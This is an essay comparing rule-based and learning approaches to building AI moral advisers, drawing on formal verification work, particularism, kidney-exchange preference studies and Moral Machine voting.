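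The priorities can themselves come from rules, such as one that a more specific instruction overrides a general one. The system could then explain to a user why rescuing Max comes before lunch, but the explanation would eventually rest on something that a person simply wrote down. Nair and Horty say that the logic of reasons doesn't have to settle which reasons hold. If the programmer reversed the priority and rewrote the rules to match, the same procedure would recommend lunch, with an equally clear explanation.

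### What a proof establishes

Written rules let people inspect a machine's reasoning and predict what it will do. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a paper that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) suggest giving care robots a "Why did you do that?" button. They also imagine letting users ask what the robot would do in another situation, which would be at least as useful in an adviser. Builders can debate the principles before anyone uses the system, and the principles won't change on their own afterwards. Charisi and colleagues think these methods work best in limited domains, so written rules would suit an adviser for hospital staff better than one for Flora.

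Engineers usually produce the formal proofs discussed at Dagstuhl by model checking, in which a program checks that a property holds in every possible run of a model of the system. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, used it to show that a software agent always chose the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". In the canal case, such a proof could show that the machine never recommends lunch when it has recorded that someone is drowning, but not that it will recognize a drowning man.

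Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a robot that used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as a test set of moral rules. The laws require a robot to protect humans, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers tested the component that ranked the robot's options on every possible combination of ratings for two or three tasks. They proved that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher point out that this showed the program followed its rules, but not whether the rules matched what people value.

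Their smart home example shows how much these two things can differ. The house had to decide how to respond to a fire at night by applying the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of -1, because lights use electricity. People couldn't escape in the dark, so the lights had to be on. That made a bad effect, the use of electricity, the means to a good one, so the doctrine ruled out the plan and the house didn't evacuate anyone.

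The reasoning was correct given the rules and values, and a machine that only added up the numbers would have turned on the lights for a total of +9. Each line of the model looks sensible when read separately, and Dennis and Fisher expect that many of the people affected would have approved the rules, so asking for their approval first might not have prevented the problem. The researchers who built the system couldn't agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the electricity use as a further result of having the lights on, and no longer as part of the means of escape.

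Proof can still help find bad rules. Engineers can start from a case where they are sure of the answer and check whether the system always gives it. They tried to verify that the smart home would evacuate its occupants in any fire, day or night. In an earlier project, they checked an unmanned aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its rules ranked harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The model checker tried every combination of four landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would use an empty public road only if no empty field was available.

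Checks like these test whether the rules agree with judgments the engineers already hold. Agreement is evidence that the rules are correct if those judgments are right, and few people doubt that a house should be evacuated in a fire. But in the hard cases that people bring to an adviser, the engineers have nothing to check the advice against.

### Where the principles come from

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that letting a machine learn from people's judgments can't replace principles, because no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe what people do or think. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and soon repeated the racist and misogynistic messages that some users sent it. Training a machine on the judgments of moral philosophers wouldn't solve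 the problem, because studies have found that biases and irrelevant factors affect philosophers' judgments too.

Kim and colleagues therefore write three principles into the machine and use observation only to find out whether an action satisfies them. The generalization principle requires you to be able to believe that your reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted as you do. Suppose you want to steal a watch from a shop because you would like to have it and can get away with it. If everyone stole in those circumstances, shops would install better security and you couldn't get away with it, so the plan fails the test. A machine could check this prediction by asking shop owners how they would react. The principle also forbids using an ambulance's siren on every trip if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once all ambulances did so.

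Another principle requires people to choose, from the actions that pass the other tests, the one they can reasonably believe will produce the most utility. Popular opinion matters here as a fact that can affect an action's results. Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap may be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, but dangerous where they don't.

The remaining principle is respect for autonomy, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. It allows you to grab a woman who is about to step in front of a car she hasn't seen. Her plan was to cross the street if no car was coming, so you aren't interfering with it.

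The three authors call their approach a hybrid because a machine could learn the relevant facts. But all the moral content comes from the written principles, so the system is top-down.

Kim and colleagues are right that a survey can't show that the majority is right. It doesn't follow that a machine trained on people's judgments would give worse advice than their system, since people can judge well without being able to justify their judgments. Written principles also need a justification. Kim and colleagues base theirs on the idea that if reasons justify my action, they must justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. They say they aren't trying to prove this tradition superior to others, and many utilitarians would keep only the principle about utility. Their system's advantage is that a critic can see which principle to dispute.

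### Rules and language models

In 2016, someone had to translate each situation into symbols before a rule-based system could reason about it. Language models can now do much of this work. In a common method, a model turns ordinary text into a program and a separate solver runs it. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of test problems about reasoning with rules, includes a solution to every problem, written in the logic programming language Prolog. It also cites research in which adding a Prolog solver improved language models' reasoning about statutes.

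*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies a similar method to moral dilemmas. The language model Gemma-4 31B picks out the dilemmas in a passage and writes the competing duties as logical constraints for Z3, a solver that can check whether a set of statements is consistent. The instructions tell the model to make the two duties mutually exclusive when possible, so a contradiction that Z3 finds may come from the instructions rather than the passage. Even a real contradiction between meeting Emma and rescuing Max wouldn't show which duty should take priority, so someone would still have to decide that.

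Researchers are also still building on Horty's ideas. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a system that uses reasons, default rules and an order of priority, as in the canal case, to decide which actions an AI agent may take. Another component then chooses among the permitted actions. The system is built to control an agent's behavior rather than to advise people. Its "moral advisor" is a human overseer, a committee or another outside authority that corrects the system.

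A debate system called CHAL comes closer to Klincewicz's idea of arguing from different theories. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) explains that people can change the ethical theory CHAL's adjudicator uses, for example from rule consequentialism to care ethics. An adviser with this option could show Flora whether her answer depends on the theory.

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) doubts that written rules can govern a language model. The model works by recognizing statistical patterns, so imposing rules on it may produce conflicts that nobody can resolve, or only superficial compliance. This is a serious worry if the model gives the advice and the rules only constrain it, but less so if the solver reaches the verdict and the model only translates. Any proof would then cover only the solver's part, though. The model could still misread Flora's question,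 or misstate the solver's reasons and leave her checking an argument that the solver never used.

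## Why skeptics doubt that morality can be written down as rules

More careful programmers might have noticed that the smart home's rules would leave people in a dark, burning house, but top-down skeptics doubt that even careful programmers could write morality down as rules. They have several separate reasons, some of which apply equally to a machine that learns.

### What a wise person sees

The oldest reason comes from Aristotle, who thought that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part" and that "judgment depends on perception". The philosopher John McDowell developed the idea in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes him as writing that people know what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Philosophers call this view the uncodifiability of morality. If no finite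 set of rules captures what a wise person sees, a machine that has only rules will sometimes give bad advice where a wise person would give good advice.

Suppose a woman's brother has gone to prison, and she asks whether to tell their mother, who is recovering from a stroke. A rule against deceiving people and a rule against distressing them both apply. A wise friend might notice that the mother asks about her son every day, has guessed that something is wrong, and finds the uncertainty worse than bad news. A programmer could add a rule about mothers who have already guessed, but the next family will differ in ways the new rule doesn't cover.

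McDowell was arguing against a common ambition of his time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, many moral theorists wanted a code that would settle what to do in any particular case, and that even someone without virtue could apply correctly. But in the medical ethics of the 1960s and 1970s, theorists who agreed on general rules still took opposite sides on the controversial questions. Many of them came to accept that applying rules well takes sensitivity and experience. A human reader can supply both, but a top-down machine has only what its programmers gave it. Its builders therefore need rules that can be applied correctly without virtue, a goal many theorists have abandoned.

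Virtue ethicists offer rules too, such as "do what is honest". English also has many words for vices, including "tactless", "grudging" and "vindictive", and it is good advice to avoid being any of these. But a machine would have to recognize tactlessness before it could warn anyone against it.

The best reply compares morality to grammar. Grammar has rules, but people can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting them. Moral rules may likewise exist even though wise people don't consult them. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, add that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless morality had a pattern, with a finite number of considerations that affect each other in regular ways. Critics respond that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that even wise people may go wrong in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

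The comparison with grammar works as a reply to McDowell, but it doesn't help programmers much. Linguists have never written down a complete grammar of English, and machines now write grammatical English because they learned it from examples. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan similarly point out that people struggle to define a procedure for playing the board game Go like an expert, but machines became experts anyway. So even if moral rules exist, learning may be the easier way to get a machine to follow them.

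One version of the claim that morality can't be written down as rules would also count against machines that learn. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that practical wisdom, as Aristotle understood it, is a power that doesn't reduce to regular sequences of events. If so, a machine that learns by finding regularities may never have it. But their question is about full virtue, and an adviser needs only to give good advice. A machine could do that by predicting what a wise person would recommend, even if it weren't wise itself.

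### Ethics from a manual

A related objection, inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas, is that a top-down machine makes moral decisions the way a person fixes a computer by following a technical manual. People would doubt the wisdom of a doctor who looked up which patient to treat first, and they have the same reason to doubt the machine.

Tyler Cook gave a qualified defense of top-down design in his dissertation (Ohio State University, *Congratulations to Tyler Cook on his Ph.D*, 2023). He accepts the objection for machines meant to handle hard decisions, such as the doctor's, where many considerations matter and no known procedure settles the question. But he thinks it fails for machines that work only where the answers are fairly uncontroversial, and there he would prefer written rules because they make a machine predictable and easy to inspect. He admits that this would disappoint many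 people in machine ethics, who hope for more.

An adviser restricted in this way could still be useful, because a question can be easy for specialists and hard for the person asking. A new hospital receptionist may not know whether she can tell a caller that his wife is a patient there, even if every experienced colleague would give her the same answer. Formosa and Ryan point to medicine and war as fields where there is already broad, though not universal, agreement on principles. A top-down adviser could help in such a field if it also recognized when a question fell outside its rules. Recognizing this takes some judgment too, and a machine that wrongly treated a hard case as easy would be worse than no machine.

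Cook also considers whether a well-tested ethical manual would do better than doctors, but he doesn't take the idea very seriously and favors the doctors. He may be too confident, because research in other fields suggests that simple rules often outperform expert judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a meta-analysis from 2000 that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. However, researchers can check a prediction about a patient against what later happens, but they can't use that method to check whether a doctor treated the right patient first.

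Part of the objection's appeal may also be rhetorical. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "mechanical" ethics as a trope that casts anyone who relies on rules as an insensitive legalist or a "humourless rule-fetishist". A machine's lack of feeling doesn't make its advice wrong. The objection that an adviser ought to have character or understanding is also a reason to distrust many learning systems.

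### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, argues that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all. His main premise, the holism of reasons, is that a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he illustrates this with a belief about color. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

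He thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in the act's favor if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a more flexible kind of principle. He held that a promise always counts in favor of keeping it, though something else may matter more. On this view, your promise to meet Emma still had some weight while you were pulling Max out of the canal. Dancy denies that promises must always have weight, and asks what happens if you have promised not to keep your next three promises.

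If Dancy is right, machines that give each value a fixed weight will sometimes weigh a value wrongly. Savulescu and Maslen's adviser would presumably count wiping the torturer's brow somewhat in your favor because it helps someone, even if other values outweighed that help. On Dancy's view, the help shouldn't count in your favor at all.

Defenders of principles answer that reasons that vary from case to case can still follow rules. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favor only if the action is consistent with the moral law. A programmer could also write that a promise counts unless it was made under duress or was to do something immoral. Horty's default logic suits such rules well because it lets one rule disable another.

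Dancy answers that a list of exceptions has no obvious stopping point, and that a complete list would no longer describe a reason. The reason to meet Emma is that you promised. The absence of duress just lets the promise count, so a rule that combines the two guarantees only that some part of it is a reason. A programmer needn't worry about this, because that guarantee is what a machine needs, and default logic can keep the promise separate from the conditions when the machine explains its advice.

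The length of the list is the more serious problem. Some philosophers shorten it with a hedge. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if it's a lie, and that's it, then it's wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which excludes games where deception is part of the fun. Both proposals are plausible accounts of what people mean, but they leave a machine to work out whether another principle overrides the rule or whether conditions are normal.

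Particularism is therefore a good reason to expect gaps in a top-down adviser, though it doesn't prove that complete rules are impossible. It is a much weaker objection to learning. Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers know a range of uses and can recognize new ones without knowing a core meaning that covers them all. A machine might learn moral considerations from examples in a similar way. But Dancy also warns that what mattered in one case may not matter in the next, so a machine could make mistakes by applying a pattern from its examples to a case that differs in some important way.

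Written principles also have an advantage that particularists tend to underrate. People make exceptions in their own favor without realizing it, and adopting a principle beforehand can make this harder. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. That probably wouldn't help Klincewicz's John, who could do so and still see a difference between Chinese people and everyone else.

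### Rules that collide

Fisher and colleagues ask what a robot that follows Asimov's laws should do if it can prevent either a grave harm to one person or a lesser harm to several. It will fail to protect someone whatever it does. The ranking of the laws doesn't help, because the conflict is within the first law.

Suppose a doctor has time either to save one patient's hand or to spare several others a night of severe pain. A machine that scores the harms and adds them up will sacrifice the hand once enough people are in pain, just as the utilitarian machine left Jones in the transmitter room once enough people were watching. The programmers could instead tell the machine to prevent grave harms first, however many lesser ones there are, but then they would have to define a grave harm. If losing a fingertip qualifies and a broken arm doesn't, the machine will save one person's fingertip rather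 than prevent a thousand broken arms. Wherever the programmers draw the line, some harms will fall just above it and others just below it.

Even rules that don't conflict contain words that need interpreting. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example "teachers must assign work appropriate to their students' abilities". A teacher who knows every fact about her students still has to judge what work is too hard for them. Similarly, a rule that people must respect property rights doesn't settle whether an exhausted runner may rest for a minute in the shade of someone else's tree.

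Cook follows Ross on how to handle conflicts between duties. Programmers can use their own considered intuitions to give some duties more weight than others, for instance by treating the duty not to harm people as usually stronger than the duty to benefit them. Ross thought people could have only "probable opinion" about what to do when duties conflict, and Cook sees no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

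This is partly fair, since human advisers can't state an exchange rate between hands and nights of pain either. But they don't have to choose one in advance for every case, as the programmers do. Appealing to skill doesn't remove the difficulty either. Annas thinks of virtue as a skill, but a reviewer of her book *Intelligent Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that she doesn't discuss how to resolve conflicts. The reviewer suggests looking at skills like engineering, where people have to deliberate about competing demands on a design.

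A learning system avoids much of the trouble with vague words because it can learn from thousands of uses of "appropriate" without a definition. It still faces conflicts, though, and its training will lead it to favor either the hand or the other patients. It may be hard to find out at what point it switches from one to the other.

### Which theory to install

A top-down machine also needs a particular set of principles, and moral philosophers don't agree on one. If the builders install a false theory, the machine will repeat the same kind of mistake with every user. Fisher and colleagues note that a manufacturer who chooses a moral code may also be imposing it on a culture with different values.

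Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on a great deal despite their theoretical disagreements. That is true, but the history of medical ethics suggests that agreement on principles tends to break down when questions become controversial.

Another reply is that the builders don't have to choose a single moral theory. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favor a "parliamentary" approach to giving AI systems values. In a moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain or vote. Suppose the builders of Flora's adviser gave 40% of the seats to utilitarianism, 25% to a theory of animal rights, and 35% to a view on which lunch isn't a moral question. The first two groups of delegates would probably join to recommend the quinoa. If the third group had 60% of the seats, it could win a simple vote. Under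 a bargaining rule, though, its delegates might give way on lunch, which they care little about, in return for support on something else.

Someone still has to assign the seats and choose the voting rule, and philosophers can disagree about those too. Even so, the approach makes it less likely that every decision will rest on a single mistaken theory. Unlike a driverless car, an adviser can also show Flora where the theories differ and leave the decision to her.

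Learning systems face a version of this problem, because moral philosophers also disagree about the right answers for the training examples. But agreeing on cases is easier than agreeing on theories, so disagreement is a somewhat stronger objection to written rules than to learning systems.

### Not enough time or information

Even if everyone accepted utilitarianism, no machine could apply it exactly. The machine would have to predict how every option would affect everyone, indefinitely into the future. A person with ten options a day has 10³⁰ possible courses of action over a thirty-day month, even without counting other people's responses.

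Halpern raised this worry at Dagstuhl. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people can make sensible decisions with limited time and information, but Fisher and colleagues report that moral philosophy has no equally developed account of "resource-bounded morality".

Utilitarians have a good reply. They distinguish the standard for judging whether an action is right from the method people should use to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing. "Buy low and sell high" describes success but is useless as advice, so an investor does better with a rule like "have a diversified portfolio". A utilitarian machine could likewise follow simple rules that usually lead to good results.

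It is hard to know how often a procedure satisfies the moral theory it is meant to follow. Cook observes that a procedure that satisfies a theory almost every time is far more predictable than one that satisfies it half the time. But measuring this requires knowing what the theory requires in a fair sample of cases, which takes the calculation that the procedure was supposed to avoid. Builders can test their rules on simple cases where the consequences are clear, and hope that the results carry over to other cases.

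Limited resources are a problem for every kind of adviser. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines learning systems as well as machines that predict consequences or follow rules, and it considers how many examples a learner needs. Human advisers have never calculated all the consequences either, yet people still find some advisers worth asking. So the argument rules out exact answers, but an adviser can be reliable without giving them.

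### What language models change

In *why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a philosopher at Northeastern University's Ethics Institute who once claimed that utilitarian and Kantian ethics suit robots but not people now thinks they suit neither. Language models can discuss the mother, the prison sentence and the daily questions without anyone having written a rule for such cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether they identify the right things.

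Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and a group of non-philosophers to identify what mattered morally in twelve short cases from earlier research. They had 590 people compare the answers in pairs, and every model did at least as well as the non-philosophers. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases, burying the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than the humans. This was a better test of the perception that McDowell had in mind, because most of what mattered had already been picked out in the earlier cases.

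Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer ones a thousand cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, emotional stories and unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging, but the test measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would pass. The result therefore also relies on earlier evidence that models do well without distractions.

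Particularists would want a model's judgment to change when something relevant changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then made the benefits of breaking it explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People in a small survey also shifted, but they responded most to personal closeness, while most models responded most to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift in the same cases as people did.

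Models treat the same rule differently in different contexts, as Dancy says a good judge would. But a good judge does so for good reasons, and a vivid description of screaming may not tell the judge anything new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on the more demanding ability to work out what a rule is for and weigh that purpose against what else is at stake.

Success at such tasks would show that an adviser can do without written rules. It would also count against the strongest version of uncodifiability, because a language model is a finite list of numbers with a fixed procedure for using them. If a model judged as well as a wise person in every case, that would show that something finite could encode that person's judgment. The model still wouldn't be a set of moral principles in the philosophers' sense. Both sides of the debate over particularism generally agree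 that a huge catalog pairing every situation with the correct verdict wouldn't count as one, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Builders could therefore produce good moral judgment without producing any principles for users to inspect.

Conflicts between rules remain hard even for a model that understands every word in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports on tests using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a study of whom people think a driverless car should spare. Larger models largely shared people's overall preferences, but they chose the same way almost every time where human answers were more mixed. An adviser like that could tell the doctor to save the hand without letting her know that the decision was close.

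## Advisers that learn from people's moral judgments

The best argument for an adviser that learns is that most people learn to tell right from wrong without learning a moral theory. A four-year-old can see that it is unfair for one child to get all the cake, although few adults could define "unfair" in a way that covers every case they would recognize. If people can become decent judges through experience and correction, perhaps a machine can too. Its builders wouldn't have to decide which moral theory is true or list every exception to every rule.

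Peter Railton raised this possibility in his 2016 talk at New York University, "Machine Morality: Building or Learning?", and developed it in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He compares morality with language. Many researchers used to think children must be born with a grammar, because they get too little instruction to work one out. Railton thinks later research has weakened this argument. Infants hear an enormous amount of speech, form expectations about what comes next, and adjust them when they are wrong.

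On Railton's account, children learn morality in much the same way, while learning to predict the people around them. By nine months, infants can work out someone's goal from their behavior. By the end of their first year, they have begun to distinguish deliberate actions from accidents. In their second year, they try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. This last finding matters most for the argument because it suggests that children do more than absorb what adults tell them.

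Railton thinks adults' moral intuitions also draw on this knowledge of people, and he has polled his students on trolley problems to explore the idea. In one case, you can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by beckoning to a man so that he steps in front of it. In another, you wave the five workers off the track, but a man nearby also sees you and steps into the trolley's path. Both gestures save five people and kill one, but 60% to 70% of the students said you shouldn't beckon, while 70% to 90% said you should wave.

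The doctrine of double effect would explain this difference, since only the beckoned man's death is a means of saving the others. But about 80% of the students also approved of diverting a trolley onto a loop where it would stop only because it hit a man, and his death is a means too. The students' views about trust fit these judgments better, since most would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving or using the loop. Railton suggests that they were partly asking what kind of person would do such a thing. He admits that classroom polls aren't controlled experiments.

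Railton's argument makes moral learning by machines plausible, but it doesn't support every method. Children learn by living with people who respond to them, which is very different from studying a file of other people's verdicts. Railton doubts that a machine should simply align itself with the values of the people it meets, because children don't. Social learning also has what he calls a dark side, because children come to prefer people they see as members of their own group. He says he has no expertise in how to build such a machine.

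### Learning from labeled cases

A group at Duke University had a more concrete plan. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Describe moral dilemmas by their features. For a kidney transplant, these might include how urgently the patient needs the kidney and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. More general features, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, could come from moral psychology and philosophy.
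2. Ask people which actions in these dilemmas are right or wrong.
3. Train a classifier, a program that finds a pattern connecting the features with people's answers.
4. Describe a new case by the same features and have the classifier predict the answer.

In their slides on the paper, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues illustrate the training step with eight made-up people. The data list six features for each person, including whether they have an address, a criminal record and an income, and a yes or no answer, as if they had applied for a loan. The classifier finds a short series of questions that reproduces all eight answers. Anyone with a criminal record gets a no. Everyone else gets a yes unless they have an address but no income.

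These questions give strange answers about some people. If two people have no criminal record and no income, the one with an address gets a no and the one without gets a yes. None of the eight examples was a person with no address, no record and no income, so the data did not rule out this result. A simpler rule, "yes to anyone with an income and no record", fits the eight answers just as well and would turn both people down. So a classifier can match every judgment in its training data and still give absurd advice about a new case.

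At least anyone can read these questions and notice the problem. Conitzer and colleagues want classifiers that people can interpret, because being able to explain why an action is right often matters in ethics. This limits which learning methods the builders can use, since many of the most powerful ones produce millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

The choice of features also limits what a machine can learn. If the data record only who dies, for example, the machine can't learn that many people think killing is worse than letting someone die. Conitzer and colleagues noticed this problem in a diagram of a runaway train, where the two options looked exactly alike. They suggested labeling one option in each decision as the passive one.

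### Who should get the kidney?

The Duke group tried a version of this method on kidney exchange. Some patients have a friend or relative willing to give them a kidney that their body would reject. Two such patients may be able to swap donors, and computer programs already arrange swaps among many pairs. Sometimes several arrangements would allow the same number of transplants, and the program has to choose between them.

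Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people online to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers said age should count and ten said it shouldn't, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. The next most common answers were health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, and general health.

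The researchers then combined these three characteristics to create eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

To turn the 8,092 choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. If patient i has score sᵢ and patient j has score sⱼ, the chance that a randomly chosen participant prefers i is

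sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The computer looks for the scores that best fit all the choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers gave the most popular patient a score of 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
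| 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Suppose a hospital must choose between a 30-year-old who drank heavily and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, both otherwise healthy. The chance that a participant would prefer the 30-year-old is 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%. An adviser that reported this figure would be more useful to the hospital than one that only named the preferred patient, because the staff would know that people were divided.

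The scores don't measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another. The top patient's score is about four times the next one's because nearly everyone preferred the top patient, but people can agree on a preference even when they think the difference is small. The participants also never compared groups of different sizes, such as two patients of one kind with three of another. So Freedman and colleagues had their program arrange as many transplants as possible first and use the scores only to break ties.

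The researchers tested the program in 20 simulations of five years each. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them the program matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, so knowing how people ranked the patients was enough for breaking ties.

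Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and don't recommend using its scores in a real exchange. The participants were online workers who may not represent the public, and nobody told them how dangerous skin cancer in remission is. They took seven minutes on average, about 15 seconds for each life-or-death choice. A machine trained on such answers reproduces people's quick reactions, which may differ from the judgments they would make after thinking and talking about the choices.

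### Letting a million people vote

People disagree about moral questions, so a machine that learns from many of them needs a way to combine their views. Conitzer and colleagues suggested building a model of each person's values and taking a vote across the models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did something close to this, using about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made in dilemmas about driverless cars on the Moral Machine website.

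The data describe each outcome by features such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are pregnant women, male athletes or dogs. From each person's choices, the system estimates how much weight that person gives to each of 23 features. It then averages everyone's weights into a single set, because a car in an emergency wouldn't have time to consult 1.3 million separate models. The car would use the average weights to score the available outcomes and pick the best.

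Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once the system has a single set of weights, every common voting rule would accept the outcome with the highest score. But the proof doesn't cover the averaging that produces those weights. Suppose two people prefer outcome A by one point each, and a third prefers outcome B by five points. A majority vote would choose A, but averaging their scores puts B ahead by a point.

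In practice this seldom happened. The researchers compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models, and the two chose the same outcome 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore approximates the simulated vote well, but the comparison doesn't show whether the individual models are accurate. Each person made about 14 choices on average, which isn't much for estimating 23 weights, although many of the errors may cancel out across so many people. The researchers had no real vote to check the result against.

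The system also treats visitors to a website as an electorate. It gives each of them an equal say, but people who never visited have none, even if the car might hit them. An adviser has less need to combine everyone's views, since it can show Flora where people disagree, just as it can show her where theories disagree.

### Prejudice in the examples

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which made racist statements in March 2016, gave critics of learning machines an example to cite. *Morality and Machines* (2016), a blog post about a talk by John Harris, uses Tay to illustrate the bottom-up approach and comments that it can be hard to guide such learning toward morality. But Tay is a weak argument against the Duke group's method. Microsoft hadn't designed it to make moral judgments, and strangers who wanted to corrupt it could choose what it learned from. Researchers who collect answers to a fixed set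 of questions have much more control over what their system learns from.

Ordinary prejudice is a harder problem because it can enter the data without anyone intending it. *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, warns that learning systems copy the biases of the people who supply their examples and probably magnify them. If the participants in the kidney study had seen each patient's race, some might have favored patients of their own race, and the machine would have learned to do the same.

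Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors on the kidney study reply with the good point that a machine can ignore irrelevant features if its builders leave them out. Most participants in the first survey didn't consider race an acceptable reason for giving one patient priority, so the researchers left it out of the descriptions. People often reject their own biases when they think about them, so the method limits the effect of their reactions to particular cases by using their judgment about which features should matter. The Moral Machine data lack this protection because they include features such as sex and whether the victims are athletes.

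Freedman and colleagues concede that leaving out a feature doesn't remove subtler forms of bias. An address can reveal a lot about someone's race or income, so a machine that isn't given race may still learn to treat races differently. The method also relies on people to recognize which features are irrelevant. If the builders had surveyed only the neighbors of Klincewicz's John, they might have included race as a relevant feature.

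Leaving out features is also much easier when a case consists of three facts about a patient. Someone who asks for advice in their own words may mention a name, a neighborhood or a church, any of which could affect the answer.

### Popular opinion and moral truth

Even if a machine has no prejudice, its predictions of what people think may not show what is right. The Utrecht post says morality is not just whatever a huge number of moral examples have in common. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object to learning from people's judgments for a similar reason.

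Conitzer and colleagues respond to the worry that a learning machine could never be morally better than people. They argue that individuals make different mistakes, which can cancel out when a machine combines their judgments. The machine might even depart from some of the answers in its training data because they don't fit the general pattern. It might also reveal principles that nobody had noticed, which people could use to improve their own judgment.

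This is right up to a point. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a moral question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because a common upbringing misleads most of them, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Combining judgments reduces the effect of individual quirks but amplifies shared errors. Railton notes how much views about interracial marriage and women's roles have changed since the 1970s. A machine trained on the majority opinions of an earlier generation would have repeated many that most people now reject.

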